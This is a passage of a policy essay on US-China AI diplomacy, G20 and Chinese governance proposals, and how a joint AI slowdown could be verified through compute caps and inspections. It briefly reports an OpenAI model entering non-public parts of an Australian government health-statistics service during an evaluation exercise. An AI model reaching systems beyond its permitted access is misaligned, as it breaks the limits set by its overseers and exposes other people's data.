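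The channel also connects only Washington and Beijing. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally, but a bilateral channel gives it no right to a warning, and a poorer country would probably be the last to hear. The two powers could copy their alerts to every affected country with very little effort.

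In Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne, neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes beyond a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. People in third countries have much to gain, because they live in many of the places where either army might fight. But the public accounts don't define a "major" operation or describe any inspections, and an officer could meet the requirement by approving an AI's plan after ten seconds.

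None of this slows AI development, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to do so. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict renting computing power to Chinese companies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new American chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

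China is behind in AI and short of chips, so its government has good reason to want the United States to accept limits. Xi's offer may still be sincere, and American negotiators could test this by proposing measures that would also restrict China, such as inspections of the largest data centres in both countries.

### Proposals that include other countries

Most governments have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. The latest attempt to include more of them came on 30 November, when Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

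The G20 is a better forum than a bilateral summit for people outside the leading states. Its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. A duty to disclose incidents to all of them would fill the gap in the bilateral channel. But the G20 works by consensus, so any text strong enough to slow the leading companies would need Trump's consent, and the G20 would have no means of enforcing it. The most likely result is a set of principles that every member can sign because they require little change. Those principles could still help a little if later negotiators used their definitions.

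Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025, three days after the White House published an action plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. China's proposals emphasise equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and help for poorer countries with infrastructure, skills and open models.

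For a government in Lusaka or Phnom Penh, this offer is in some ways more attractive than Amodei's entente, because it doesn't require support against a rival bloc. It also suits China, which would gain influence and customers. It is mainly a plan for spreading AI, with general language about safety but no limit on how quickly anyone may build more capable systems. An impartialist would want the British proposal's stronger approach to danger combined with the Chinese proposal's stronger approach to sharing. As they stand, neither proposal would firmly promise foreigners protection from danger or a share of AI.

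### Checking that a rival has slowed down

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress together. The most important of those tools is verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its word.

Some pacing rules are harder to verify than others. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is easy to state but hard to check, because an inspector must know what a company's own researchers are doing with an unreleased model. Evaluators embedded in a San Francisco company could find this out. But no American laboratory would give an employee's level of access to someone working for the Chinese government, who could take its methods home, and Chinese laboratories would be just as wary of Americans.

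Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that block models until their safety measures are good enough. His reasons concern pacing at home, but caps would also suit a treaty between hostile governments. Each side could check the other's compliance more easily, because chips and electricity use leave evidence outside a data center, and counting chips is much easier than agreeing on whether a model is safe.

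In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one way to do the counting. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could later check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track where large numbers of chips went, so that nobody could assemble a secret data centre. Tracking the chips is the hard part, because China is building up its own chip industry, partly because of American controls, and inspectors would have to track production that they can't now see.

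The Cold War offers a modest precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not roam the factory and read the designs. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly monitor the power supply and the chips going in without reading anyone's code. But forbidden research is much harder to recognise than a missile, and the chips that run a hospital's chatbot can also run a secret experiment.

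Inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose, for example, that a secret project needs 12 months to gain a dangerous advantage, and inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing it each month. They would have about a 72% chance of catching it in time, or 93% if the monthly chance were 20%. But if AI had sped up research so much that the project needed only three months, those figures would fall to 27% and 49%.

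So the speed of progress affects whether anyone can police a slowdown. An agreement that starts early, while cheating still takes a long time, can work with rather poor inspections, but one that starts during rapid self-improvement needs inspections far better than any that exist. This is the strongest reason to want even modest pacing now, because a few months gained before then could also go toward building and testing the means of inspection.

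The planned exchanges on testing could be a start. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could obstruct even this. If two governments tested the same model with the same methods, they would at least know whether they measured danger in the same way.

### How likely an agreement looks

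The chance of success, *a* in the earlier expression, depends on what counts as an agreement. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. These promises could lower the risk of war, but they wouldn't change who builds superintelligence or how soon, so they do little to raise the chance of an agreement that could replace the race.

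A verified joint slowdown looks much less likely. The American president opposes global rules, and his Treasury Secretary describes the lead as a defence. The two governments have not said publicly what incidents they would report, let alone how they would inspect each other's data centres. Time is also short. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could be capable of enormous damage in 6 to 12 months. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and much of their agenda concerns tariffs.

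Still, the chance seems higher than it was when Aschenbrenner called such a deal close to hopeless. In 2024 few people in power thought AI was dangerous enough to slow down for. By the end of 2026 the heads of several leading companies had supported slower progress, Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed or paused some of their training, and both presidents had accepted that AI accidents are a shared problem. A serious accident could move them closer to a deal, but it could also convince each government that it needs the strongest AI to protect itself.

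No one has a sound method for estimating the probability of a verified slowdown before the critical period. It seems considerably less likely than not, but a chance of 10 to 20% is plausible. That range includes the break-even point of 12 to 13% in niplav's published estimate, but is far below the break-even point of 52% if America were certain to win.

Governments can also change the chance by what they do next. Detailed rules for the alert channel, joint tests and a trial inspection of one data centre in each country would barely reduce the United States' lead. If China refused these steps, that would be important for the United States to learn while it was still ahead.
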